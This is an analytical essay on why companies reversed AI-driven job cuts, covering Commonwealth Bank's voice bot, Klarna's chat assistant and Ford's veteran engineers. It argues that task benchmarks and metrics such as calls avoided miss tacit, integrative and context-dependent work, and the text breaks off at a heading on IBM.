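# Reversed AI Job Replacements as Evidence of What Benchmarks Miss

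## Tasks, jobs and the step from a test score to a job cut

A reversed substitution happens when an organisation gives staff work to an AI system and later returns some or all of it to people. For example, in July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after bringing in an AI voice bot. Within weeks it dropped the plan and told Information Age, an Australian technology news outlet, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

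Developers and researchers use task benchmarks, which are fixed sets of separate tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI systems. On at least one benchmark of office work, the leading systems now match or beat experienced professionals on most tasks. Yet some employers that replaced workers with AI have brought people back. The tests may leave out part of the work, but an employer may also have misread a sound measurement or relied on a number that never measured ability. An outsider cannot tell from the reversal alone which of these happened. Telling them apart requires looking carefully at the steps between a test score and a job cut.

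### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation mostly analyse tasks rather than jobs. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a new technology takes over or speeds up. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) gives the usual explanation of how employers bundle tasks, a trade-off between the gains from specialisation and the costs of coordination. If one clerk takes complaints and another issues refunds, each gets faster, but the first must now explain every case to the second, and some details get lost. AI can change these coordination costs too, so the boundary of a job may move even where AI fully automates none of its tasks.

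Counting the tasks AI can do is therefore a poor guide to which jobs it will replace. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) write in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks", and they model a job with only two tasks. AI can either assist with one task inside the job, or do that task by itself while a person does the other. If the tasks can be separated at little cost (a weak bundle), AI takes over its task and the job shrinks. If separating them is costly (a strong bundle), AI makes the worker better at the job and the worker stays.

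Notes on a talk at Princeton that discusses the same model list three things that make a bundle strong: a need to synchronise actions, knowledge from one task that carries over to another, and outcomes that an employer can only measure jointly. The notes use radiology as an example. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists, yet the specialty is now among the best paid and is hiring at record levels. The notes attribute this to the job's other tasks of talking to patients, consulting surgeons and deciding hard cases. Radiology is only one occupation, though, and it was chosen after the outcome was known. Employers can't use the model to determine in advance whether a call centre job is a weak or strong bundle, and some may find out only by trying to separate its tasks.

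### How O*NET writes a job down

To test AI on the tasks in a job, somebody first has to list them. The standard list in the United States is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database that the Department of Labor sponsors. It has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with full data, and more than 19,000 task statements. The tasks are grouped into about 2,000 detailed work activities, which are grouped into 325 intermediate ones and then 41 general ones, such as "Getting Information". The data come from workers in the jobs, occupational experts, job postings, machine learning tools and other sources.

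O*NET OnLine lists thirteen tasks for customer service representatives, including keeping records of customer interactions, determining charges, adjusting bills, referring unresolved grievances to the right department, and reviewing insurance policy terms to see whether they cover a loss. The list describes the occupation across thousands of employers rather than any particular job, so a worker on a bank's phone line would recognise most of the tasks but may never have done some of them. The list also doesn't explain how the tasks relate to one another.

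The same O*NET entry has some information about how the job's tasks connect. Of the workers who answered O*NET's questions, 57% rated working with a group or team as extremely important, and 37% gave that rating to coordinating or leading others. But researchers can't assign a rating to an AI system as a piece of work and grade the result, so those who want to measure AI against jobs use the task statements.

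Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) did this on the largest scale in *GPTs are GPTs*. Using O*NET's 19,265 tasks and its detailed work activities, they had human raters and GPT-4 judge whether access to a language model, or to software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs to do the work at the same quality. They call this exposure. By their estimate, around 80% of US workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected. They warned that technical feasibility does not guarantee automation, and that it is unclear whether occupations can be broken down entirely into tasks. If occupations cannot, they wrote, the exposure analysis would largely fail.

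*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a critique from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argues that policy analysts have adopted the scores more readily than the warnings that came with them. Its main objection is that an itemised list of tasks cannot capture "the connective tissue between items". It cites a replication by Yin and colleagues, who applied the 2023 scoring rules with three newer models and got average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisory roles and occupations that mix cognitive with physical tasks, which Lund and colleagues take as a sign that the method works less well where judgment and relationships matter. This is fairly weak evidence, because the models might also disagree if the task statements for those occupations are vague or if one model tends to give higher scores than another.

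### From a sample of tasks to an empty desk

A benchmark goes further than an exposure score because an AI system does the work and somebody grades it. That is expensive, so benchmark builders test only a sample of tasks. For OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work and matched them to tasks in O*NET. The 220 released tasks touch 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities (63%), but only 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks (14%), where 1,470 is apparently the total for the chosen occupations.

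How a benchmark's items are chosen matters as much as how many there are. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 12% took their items solely from readily available datasets, while another 27% did so in part. The paper illustrates the risk with a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. The contest's problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

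With these pieces in place, the reasoning behind a replacement looks like this:

1. The AI system does well on the tasks in the test.
2. The tasks in the test represent the tasks on the occupation's list.
3. The list represents the job as people do it in this organisation.
4. Therefore the AI system can do the job.
5. Therefore the organisation can do without the people who do it now.

Probably no manager sets the argument out so formally, and many skip the list of tasks and go straight from an impressive test to the job, but they still make the same assumption. A reversal shows most directly that the last line was false, or at least that the employer came to think so. If the AI system failed at the work itself, the most likely errors are in the two claims about representation. A benchmark with more tasks, better chosen, can represent the list more faithfully, but if part of the job was never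 written down as a task, even testing every item on the list would miss it.

The argument can also fail at other points. The product an employer installs may be weaker than the model that was tested. Even if the AI system does the job well enough, the cut may be a mistake because demand rises and the organisation needs the people as well. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages, and an employer can make a mistake at any stage without learning much about what AI can do. The Commonwealth Bank's phrase about "business considerations" would fit several of these explanations.

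### Work that does not make the list

Three sorts of work are especially likely to be missing from a list of tasks, from a test built on one, or from both.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully write down as instructions. For example, an account manager might read a two-line email from a long-standing client, sense that the client is about to leave, and call instead of replying. If asked how they knew, the manager might say that the email sounded off, which is true but wouldn't help a trainee recognize the same signs.

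Integrative work makes separate pieces fit together. For example, someone compiling a quarterly report notices that the sales and finance chapters give different revenue figures, gets the two departments to agree on one, and corrects the chart and summary that used the other. Each chapter was a finished task and might have passed inspection by itself.

In context-dependent work, the right answer depends on facts about the organisation, the customer or the history that are missing from the request. For example, an invoice may be correctly made out and due on Friday, but the company should hold it because it has been in dispute with that supplier since spring. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined three benchmarks of paid digital work and found that all three separate their tasks from a company's general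 policies, processes and strategy.

These overlap in practice but call for different remedies. An AI system might need only access to the dispute file to handle the invoice. No file would resolve the email problem, and the quarterly report needs a person or system responsible for the whole document.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that "We can know more than we can tell." The labour economist David Autor later used this to explain why computers had automated some jobs and not others. A conventional program carries out steps that a programmer has spelled out. People can ride a bicycle, tell a joke or recognise an adult's face in a baby photograph without being able to spell out how, so nobody could write a program to do the same. Autor called this Polanyi's paradox. Managers and professionals spend much of their time on judgments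 of this kind, so a good deal of well-paid work seemed beyond what computers could do.

Machine learning considerably weakens the argument, because AI learns from examples and does not need the rule. Autor himself, in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), calls AI "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge". There is some evidence of this in customer support. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) describes how an assistant trained on the conversations of successful support workers was rolled out to more than 5,000 workers and spread the successful workers' unwritten habits of conversation to the rest. A skill's being tacit is therefore no proof that AI will never have it.

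The evidence is limited because the assistant helped workers who were still dealing with customers, and it learned from conversations the company had recorded. An assistant has much less to learn from when a skill leaves no record, such as knowing which colleague to ask. There may also be fewer examples over time because, according to the same paper, workers begin to withhold what they know when they expect an employer to use it against them.

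### What a test measures

The underlying problem is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the concept for traits such as personality, which can't be measured directly the way height can.

Suppose an office hires secretaries by typing test. The test is fair and measures typing accurately and consistently, but it is a poor measure of whether someone will be a good secretary, because a fast typist may still double-book the director. The office's mistake is to treat a typing score as a measure of the whole job. People make the same mistake when they treat an AI's benchmark score as proof that it can do a job.

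Researchers divide construct validity into parts, two of which matter here. A test has content validity if it covers all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure, which the typing test does not. It has convergent validity if its results agree with those of different tests of the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains why such agreement gives some reason to trust a group of benchmarks, provided that they do not agree equally well with tests of everything else. But three typing tests would agree closely even though none of them tests whether someone can manage a diary. Similarly, agreement among several benchmarks of office work is not reassuring if they all leave out the same part of the job.

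Bean and colleagues found that only 53% of the papers they reviewed offered any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark, and that fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, before the recent wave of benchmarks built from professional work, so the share using complete real-world tasks may well be higher today.

### What an employer can point to

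An employer who cuts jobs because of AI may have any of three kinds of evidence. A public benchmark is the furthest removed from the workplace. It measures a model's general performance, without testing it on the company's own customers, software or rules. The points above about samples and lists all apply to it.

A company pilot tests the AI system on the organisation's own cases, so it includes some of the context that benchmarks leave out. But pilots tend to be short, managers may choose easier cases for them, and experienced staff are still there to catch errors. If a staff member fixes one answer in ten without reporting it, the pilot looks like a success, and the job cut then removes the person who was fixing the errors.

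Operating metrics, such as the number of calls a bot keeps away from staff, don't show whether staff have less work. AMR Times, a regional Australian newspaper, relayed a report that Commonwealth Bank insisted its voice bot had cut call volumes by 2,000 a week but had to concede that calls had risen. Both statements can be true. Suppose staff used to take 20,000 calls a week, customers start making 3,000 more, and the bot handles 2,000. Staff now take 21,000 calls, even though the bot has kept 2,000 away from them. A count of calls also doesn't show which calls the bot took. If it takes the balance enquiries, the residual work, meaning the share of the job left to people, consists of fraud cases and bereavements, which take longer.

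A metric of this kind does not test ability as a benchmark does, so its failure does not count directly against any benchmark. Neither the bank's statement nor the union's account in Information Age mentions a benchmark score. To use a reversal as evidence of what benchmarks miss, one also has to show that the AI system fell short at an identifiable part of the work and that the benchmarks leave out that part.

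## Customer service staff brought back at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

### The voice bot at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank's voice bot started answering its customer enquiry line in June 2025. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot worked out what each caller wanted and passed the call to a specialist where necessary. The bank said it was automating simple queries so that its teams could focus on complex ones "that need empathy and experience". It apparently justified the cut by arguing that it needed fewer people once the bot handled the simple queries, and it never claimed that the bot could do a service worker's whole job.

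The 45 roles were a small part of a contact centre staff of about 2,400, and the bank had some 220 other frontline jobs open in retail banking at the time. Sources differ on how many job cuts they attribute to the bot. *Voice bot to replace CBA jobs*, a notice from the Finance Sector Union, which represents the bank's staff, counted 90 cuts in total and attributed 45 to the bot. The other cuts included messaging specialists, whose work the bank also does in India. Campbell (2025), in *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts*, attributed all 90 to the bot.

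Reports differ on whether the bot had already reduced calls by 2,000 a week, the only public figure behind the bank's decision. Campbell, citing the Australian Financial Review, writes that the bank said it had. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) describes the reduction as one the bank expected. If the figure was a forecast, the bank cut the jobs before it knew whether the bot was reducing calls.

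Either way, 2,000 calls a week is only about 44 for each of 45 full-time workers, or nine a day. Removing that many calls would have freed 45 people only if each call took most of an hour. The bank may have had other reasons for arriving at 45, but the only public figure isn't enough to explain it.

The union and the bank describe what went wrong differently. The Finance Sector Union's *WIN* reports that members called the bank's claim of falling call volumes "an outright lie". They said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union says it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes.

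The bank's own statement is much vaguer. In identical wording, the bank told Information Age and the trade publication behind HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* that the assessment contained an error, that the roles were not redundant, and that it "should have been more thorough". The statement does not mention calls, overtime or the bot. The union is more specific, saying management conceded that it had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), a summary of the Australian Financial Review's report, falls in between, with the bank conceding that workloads had increased.

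If the union is right, managers knew that calls were up and assumed they would soon fall. That would be a mistake about demand, which the bank could also have made after launching a better website, so it is weak evidence about whether the bot understood callers. Neither side said how many callers the bot misrouted or how many hung up and rang again, which would help show how capable it was.

The bank restored all 45 roles on 21 August, after a review that *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) describes as lasting three weeks. Staff could keep their jobs, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. Matt Comyn, the chief executive, said the bank had apologised to them. "Brought back" is a loose description, because the bank cancelled the cut before the workers had left. It never ran the phone lines with the bot and without those 45 workers,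 so how well that would have worked is unknown. The bank also reversed its decision a few days before the next tribunal hearing, so union pressure is another possible explanation for the reversal.

The bank continued to cut jobs after this episode. By September 2026, the union had counted more than 1,000 cuts that year, many of them in technology, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The bank said more than 500 of the people affected had moved into other roles.

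### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, gave its AI a much larger share of the work. In early 2024 it launched a chat assistant built on OpenAI's models. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reproduces the announcement. The assistant handled refunds, returns, payment problems, cancellations, disputes and incorrect invoices in 23 markets and more than 35 languages. Customers could still choose to talk to a person.

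After one month, Klarna reported that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers finished in under two minutes instead of eleven, were as satisfied as those who dealt with people, and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit in 2024. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained that the $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for outside service suppliers and what it now expected to pay them. That makes it a firmer number than the bank's 2,000 calls, though it was still a forecast.

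Press accounts often describe the 700 as people whom Klarna fired and then rehired. Information Age writes that Klarna rehired some of its service staff after replacing them with chatbots, and the trade publication CX Dive says it laid off workers in 2024. Klarna denies this. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the company employed no customer service agents and bought the service from large suppliers. ITPro's *Klarna's AI assistant is doing the work of 700 people* makes a slightly weaker claim, that outsourcing firms employed most of about 3,000 agents and would move those Klarna no longer needed to other clients. Klarna also told Gizmodo that it had made no cuts because of the assistant. People easily confuse the 700 with the roughly 800 of its own staff that Klarna laid off in 2022, because the numbers are close. Those layoffs came well before the assistant existed, and according to Siemiatkowski,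 none of the people laid off worked in customer service.

The 700 therefore referred to an equivalent amount of work, not a count of dismissals. Workers were still affected, because Klarna bought less of their labour. Siemiatkowski said the company's average need had dropped from 3,000 agents to a little more than 2,000, while Euronews (2024) reported a spokesperson's figure of around 2,300. Klarna could not vouch for whether the suppliers had found other work for everyone.

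Klarna's own workforce also shrank over this period, from 5,527 employees in December 2022 to 3,422 two years later, mostly because Klarna stopped replacing people who left. A spokesperson said in *Klarna froze hiring because of AI* (Hogg, 2024) that AI did not directly explain the fall during 2023, but Siemiatkowski later credited AI with helping to cause the whole reduction. The reduction is not evidence about the chat assistant, because most of the service agents were not on Klarna's payroll.

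The equivalence to 700 agents is hard to interpret. At eleven minutes each, 2.3 million chats add up to about 420,000 hours, or 600 hours per agent in a month, nearly four times a full-time worker's hours. Service agents probably handle several chats at once, so the eleven minutes measured how long the customer was in the chat, not how long an agent worked on it. Customers benefit from getting an answer in two minutes, but that does not mean the assistant removed nine minutes of labour from each chat.

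The conversion from workload to staff also seems to have changed. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the assistant was handling 1.3 million errands a month, the work of about 800 people. That is roughly 1,600 errands per person, whereas the 2024 figures imply 3,300 chats per person. Some of the difference may be because an errand can take more than one chat, or because errands have become harder. But the rise from 700 to 800 "agents" doesn't show that the assistant helped more customers.

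### What Klarna reversed

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg, in an interview carried in The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), that the pursuit of lower costs had gone too far. Cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor when organising this", he said, and the result was "lower quality". Most reports took "this" to mean the chatbot. It may well have meant the whole service operation, including the people, in which case cheap human service was part of the quality problem. Klarna had been outsourcing more of its work as well as automating it. An article by March, *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (2025), reports a podcast interview later that month in which Siemiatkowski complained that outsourced agents had "limited product knowledge and followed rigid templates".

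Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tried Klarna's assistant in 2024 and found that it recited the company's documents accurately and then quickly passed him on to a person. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, quotes his description of it as "a filter to get to customer support". This is one person's test, but few other accounts of the assistant come from outside Klarna and its business partners. *Klarna*, a page on the website of its software supplier, OpenAI, repeats the figures from Klarna's announcement. Kantrowitz adds that at launch the assistant could not tell customers why Klarna had turned them down for certain services.

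Explaining a rejection depends on context, since the answer is in the customer's record and not in the question. Klarna's assistant couldn't do this at first, but by May 2025 it could, and Siemiatkowski said that it was moving into "level-two support", the harder queries that a first-line agent would normally pass on. The original limit may have had more to do with what the assistant could look up, or what Klarna allowed it to tell customers, than with the underlying model's ability.

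Klarna started small, with a pilot of two new service agents who logged in from home and chose their own hours in what Siemiatkowski called "an Uber type of setup". He hoped to recruit students, people in rural areas and enthusiastic customers, and eventually to replace the few thousand outsourced agents Klarna still used. Klarna told Ivanova that, apart from these freelancers, it was still not replacing employees who left, and that it was "very much still AI-first". Its promise that a customer could always reach a person largely repeated its 2024 announcement.

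Klarna's case is a partial reversal at most. The company dropped its emphasis on cost and started recruiting service agents. But according to Kantrowitz, the new agents were for "higher-end conversations" that Klarna had previously outsourced, so the work was moving from one group of people to another. No source identifies a type of query that Klarna moved from its AI assistant back to people. Siemiatkowski himself said that the headlines were wrong and that AI would do more of the work.

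The later figures are consistent with that. On Klarna's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, CX Dive reports. In early 2026 he said the assistant answers easy questions and described human help as a "VIP experience". He also expected Klarna's workforce to fall from 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, according to Fortune (2026). In October 2026 the Associated Press still listed Klarna among the companies that had brought people back, in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026). That description is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the chatbot had failed.

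Almost all of this evidence comes from Klarna, mostly from its chief executive, Siemiatkowski. He had reason to present the company as efficient because it spent most of the period preparing to sell shares to the public, and it listed in New York in September 2025. Commonwealth Bank at least faced an opponent with an interest in contradicting it, and both had to appear before a tribunal. Klarna's admission about quality deserves more weight than its success figures because it was embarrassing to make. But it was also Siemiatkowski's vaguest claim, and he gave no measurement of how far quality had fallen or for which customers.

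### Why closed contacts are a poor measure

The two companies relied on similar measures. The bank counted calls avoided, and Klarna reported average handling time, which is how long a contact lasts on average. Call centres have long used both measures, which help them plan how many people to put on a shift. But both track individual contacts, while customers care about getting a problem solved, which may take one contact or several, or may never happen.

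A chat can end after two minutes because the customer got an answer, gave up, or went to look for a phone number. In each case the log records a short, closed contact, which looks good. Orosz's chat would have been short too. If a company counts chats like his as handled by the bot, a bot that only passes people on quickly will have excellent figures.

To illustrate the effect on staff with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 customers contact a company every week, with one problem each. A bot handles 4,000 of them, spending two minutes on each and always solving the problem. Staff spend an average of eight minutes on each of the other 6,000, which adds up to 800 hours of work a week.

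The company now gives the bot another 2,000 fairly easy problems, which staff used to settle in five minutes each. The bot again spends two minutes on each but solves only half. The other 1,000 customers come back and insist on a person. Each of these conversations takes twelve minutes because the agent has to find out what the bot told the customer and sometimes undo it. Staff therefore spend 12,000 minutes on the returning customers, more than the 10,000 they would have spent handling all 2,000 problems themselves.

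| Per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts the bot closes | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Bot's share of all contacts | 40% | 55% |
| Contacts staff answer | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Average handling time, all contacts | 5.6 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| Staff hours | 800 | 833 |

The staff have 4% more work than before, but a manager who looked only at the first four rows would miss this. They would conclude that the bot was doing 50% more, that handling time was steady and that the company could probably do without a sixth of its service staff. Counting the calls staff answer would not reveal the problem either, because that number has fallen.

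If staff used to need *t* minutes for a problem and need *r* minutes when it comes back from the bot, extending the bot saves staff time only when the share of problems that come back is below *t*/*r*. Here that is 5/12, or about 42%, so the bot must solve more than about 58% of the additional problems to save any time. A bot that solved 80% of them would be well worth having, but the company could not distinguish it from one that solved too few by looking at calls avoided or average handling time.

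The example assumes that everyone with an unsolved problem comes back, but some customers will pay a charge they could have disputed or take their business elsewhere. This reduces the work for staff, so worse service can look more efficient even when measured by staff hours.

Klarna's 25% drop in repeat inquiries is a better measure than the other two because it concerns what happens after the chat closes. It partly answers the objection, and it is a reason not to assume that Klarna's assistant behaved like the bot in the example. How much it answers depends on details the announcement leaves out, such as how soon a customer had to return to count as a repeat and whether customers who left the chat and phoned instead were counted. The figure also can't separate customers whose problem was solved from customers who gave up. When Kantrowitz wrote about the assistant in May 2025, Klarna was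 giving the same 25% and the same two and eleven minutes as in its first month, although the assistant had since taken on harder work. Performance may have stayed that steady, or Klarna may not have updated the numbers.

Satisfaction scores have a different weakness. Klarna reported in both years that the assistant scored as well as human agents on average, but the two were not getting the same queries. In the interview that March reports, Siemiatkowski said that AI often handles basic tasks such as checking a payment more efficiently than people do, while satisfaction on complex problems tends to be higher with a skilled agent. If the assistant gets mostly easy queries and the agents get mostly hard ones, their average scores could be equal even if the agents would do better on nearly everything. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar queries to the assistant or an agent, or at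 least compare scores within each kind of query.

The comparison with the past has a similar problem. Siemiatkowski conceded that Klarna "was not necessarily the best company in the world" at automated phone menus and FAQ pages. A decent help page would probably have prevented some of the chats that the assistant closed in its first month. March suggests that other companies struggled to repeat Klarna's results because they had already dealt with the easy queries before chatbots of this kind arrived. "The work of 700 agents" is therefore partly a measure of how much avoidable work Klarna had been paying agents to do.

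A company could avoid most of these errors by tracking each problem instead of each contact. It would record when a customer first got in touch, link every later chat, call and email about the same problem, and check some weeks later whether the problem was settled and how many minutes of staff time it had taken. This is harder than counting closed chats, because phone and chat systems often keep separate records and somebody has to decide when two contacts concern the same problem. Overtime is a cruder measure but easy to get. If the union's account is right, Commonwealth Bank was already offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones when it declared 45 roles redundant. In that case, its rosters would have been a better guide to its staffing needs than the number of calls the bot had taken.

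## Experienced engineers at Ford and human resources staff at IBM

A carmaker may not learn of a bad design until thousands of owners have driven the car for years, whereas a customer who gets a bad answer from a chatbot usually finds out within days. In June 2026 Ford said it had expected too much of AI in engineering and had spent three years adding about 350 veteran engineers, known inside the company as "gray beards".

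### Ford's account

Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, gave the explanation in remarks that Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* relays from Bloomberg. He said Ford had "mistakenly" thought that introducing AI and "ingesting the design requirements that we had" would produce a high-quality product. A design requirement states in writing what a part must do, such as the temperature it must withstand. Poon also said Ford had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers. Some of them left before Ford could use their knowledge in its automated systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*.

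Ford (2026) describes the veterans as internal auditors, free from daily production schedules, who run mandatory weekly design reviews. Before the drawings reach a factory, they look for points where a part might fail. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that they also train junior staff and reprogram AI tools that were not working well.

Reports differ on what the disappointing AI was for. Bussewitz says it was for quality control. Moore (2026), in *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality*, writes that executives had relied on AI to help bring vehicles to market, expecting good results from existing design requirements. Moore's account fits Poon's words better.

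The difference matters because Ford's AI inspection tools seem to work, and a camera can be very good at spotting a loose connector but no help in deciding where the connector should go. Two of the tools, AiTriz and MAIVS, use live video and smartphone images to check that workers have installed the right trim and fitted every electrical connection, according to MENA TECH. Ford told Rogelberg that its vision system runs in 33 plants with more than 1,000 cameras. At one plant, about 40 oil pumps a month left the line with faulty seals in 2023, and none did after AI checks began in April 2024, according to *Ford introduces artificial intelligence for quality control*, an article on a minor news site. A Ford spokesperson told Bussewitz that AI had been "an important part of our quality gains".

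### Whether AI had replaced the engineers

Many news outlets reported that Ford had replaced engineers with AI. *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* (Bradley, 2026) says that Ford fired many engineers in favour of AI, and *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (Ziegler, 2026) gives a similar account. So does the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The database's software classified articles about Ford's announcement inconsistently, labelling some as reports of harm caused by AI and others as background.

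Ford's statements don't support the story of a mass replacement. The company told Rosenholtz that it had added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", and wrote in its own article that it hired roughly 300. Rogelberg reports that the group includes former Ford employees and people from suppliers. Internal promotions and first-time hires from suppliers are not cases of Ford rehiring workers it had replaced with AI. Neither Ford's statements nor Rogelberg's article mentions a layoff in which AI took over engineers' jobs. Poon said only that experienced people "left", which could include retirements, buyouts and job cuts for other reasons.

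The timing doesn't fit very well either. Ford started adding veterans in mid-2023, three years before the announcement, but the oil pump checks began in April 2024 and AiTriz in December 2024. The veterans therefore began arriving before Ford had the inspection tools they supposedly came to correct. Ford's quality problems are older still. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ford Admits It Faces Years of Trouble* (2022) reports that in December 2022 the chief executive, Jim Farley, told a group of retired Ford engineers that fixing quality would take several years, adding, "We didn't lose it in just one or two years." An earlier AI design tool may have made matters worse, but Poon doesn't name one in the published remarks.

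Most likely, Ford lost expertise over a long period, hoped AI would make up for it, and found that it did not. This is a weaker kind of reversed substitution than the headlines suggest. It is still useful evidence, because a senior engineer has said publicly what the company believed about written requirements and why that belief was wrong.

### What the quality ranking can show

Ford gave its account while celebrating a success: the market research firm J.D. Power had just ranked it first among mass-market brands in its yearly study of new cars, up from tenth the year before. JD Power (2026) reported 152 problems per 100 vehicles for Ford, against an average of 177 for mass-market brands.

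The ranking is not enough to establish that the veterans caused Ford's improvement. Ford's score improved by 41 problems per 100 vehicles in a year, but the whole industry improved by 17, from 192 to 175, so Ford would probably have gained something without doing anything special. Ford says its biggest improvement was in infotainment, because of better software, whereas Poon's department designs hardware. Ford also merged its engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality teams in 2023, replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas, involved suppliers earlier and overhauled its software testing. Nobody has published a comparison between models that the veterans reviewed and models that they didn't, which would be the obvious way to isolate their contribution.

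The study is also a poor test of the veterans' job. It covers problems in the first 90 days of ownership, and the largest contributor to the industry's improvement this year was better cupholders. A part that wears out in its fourth year would not appear. J.D. Power's separate dependability study covers older cars, and Used Car News' *Study Names Most Dependable Auto Brand* lists that study's top three mass-market brands for 2026 as Buick, MINI and Chevrolet. But Ford built those older cars before most of its changes could have had much effect, so its absence from the top three is weak evidence about the veterans' work.

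Warranty costs are closer to what the reviews are meant to improve. According to FOX 13, Ford says these costs fell in 2025 and should fall again in 2026. Farley described a benefit of "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars". Rosenholtz attributes this benefit to the engineers, but in Rogelberg's longer quotation, Farley is talking about lower warranty and recall costs in general.

Recalls are less encouraging. Ford set an industry record for the number of recalls in 2025, and Rosenholtz notes that 2026 may bring fewer recalls but more affected vehicles. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, called recall costs a lagging measure and could not say when they would start to fall. That is reasonable, since many of today's recalls come from designs that are years old, so it is also too early to say how much the veterans have achieved.

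### What a design requirement leaves out

A design can satisfy every written requirement and still be a bad one. Suppose an AI system has to design the wiring for a sensor on a truck's engine. The connector must keep out water and survive the engine's heat, and the wire must be 300 mm long, give or take 5 mm. The wire runs from a clip on the truck's body to the connector on the engine, a distance of 285 mm, also give or take 5 mm. The system picks a suitable connector, and every part meets its requirement.

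The first problem is an interaction between parts. An engine sits on rubber mounts and rocks when the driver accelerates. Suppose the rocking moves the connector up to 12 mm further from the clip.

| | Wire | Gap | Slack at rest | Slack when the engine rocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average parts | 300 mm | 285 mm | 15 mm | 3 mm |
| Shortest wire, widest gap | 295 mm | 290 mm | 5 mm | −7 mm |

Most trucks are fine, very likely including the prototypes. But in a few, the wire is 7 mm too short and tugs at the connector whenever the driver pulls away, even though every part is within tolerance. Neither the requirement for the wire nor the one for the engine mounts mentions the other part.

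The second problem is a forgotten failure. On an earlier truck, rainwater ran down the wire into the connector. Engineers solved this by letting the wire dip below the connector, so that the water dripped off first. The old drawing still shows the dip but not the reason for it, so anyone trying to save a few centimetres of wire would probably remove the dip.

The third problem appears only during manufacturing. The worker has to reach behind a hose and push the connector in by feel, and it clicks just before it is all the way in. A half-inserted connector carries current well enough to pass the electrical test at the end of the line, but it shakes loose months later.

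A veteran might catch all three in an afternoon's review. Ford's cameras might catch the third, if they have a clear view behind the hose. They would not catch the short wire, because that connector is properly in place when the truck leaves the factory.

Not all of this is tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people cannot fully write down. An engineer who has seen the failure can write a new rule requiring 30 mm of slack, and ordinary software can calculate the slack once somebody enters how far the engine moves. The habit of looking at a drawing and being suspicious of that particular wire is much harder to write down. Much of the veterans' knowledge is probably unwritten only because nobody has had the time or a reason to write it.

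Poon told reporters that AI is "only as good as the information you use to train it", which is a complaint about the information Ford gave the system. A system with access to decades of warranty claims, repair reports and old drawings might do much better. Rosenholtz suggests that the veterans are training their own replacements. Ford has not said this, but when the veterans improve the AI tools, as Ford has asked them to, they do transfer some of their knowledge to the tools.

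The example also suggests how a task benchmark could miss the problem. If the benchmark supplied the written requirements and graded the design against them, the wiring would get full marks, because the grader would use the same incomplete list as the designer. But Ford has not published a design that its AI got wrong, so how often this happened there is unknown.

### IBM's 94%

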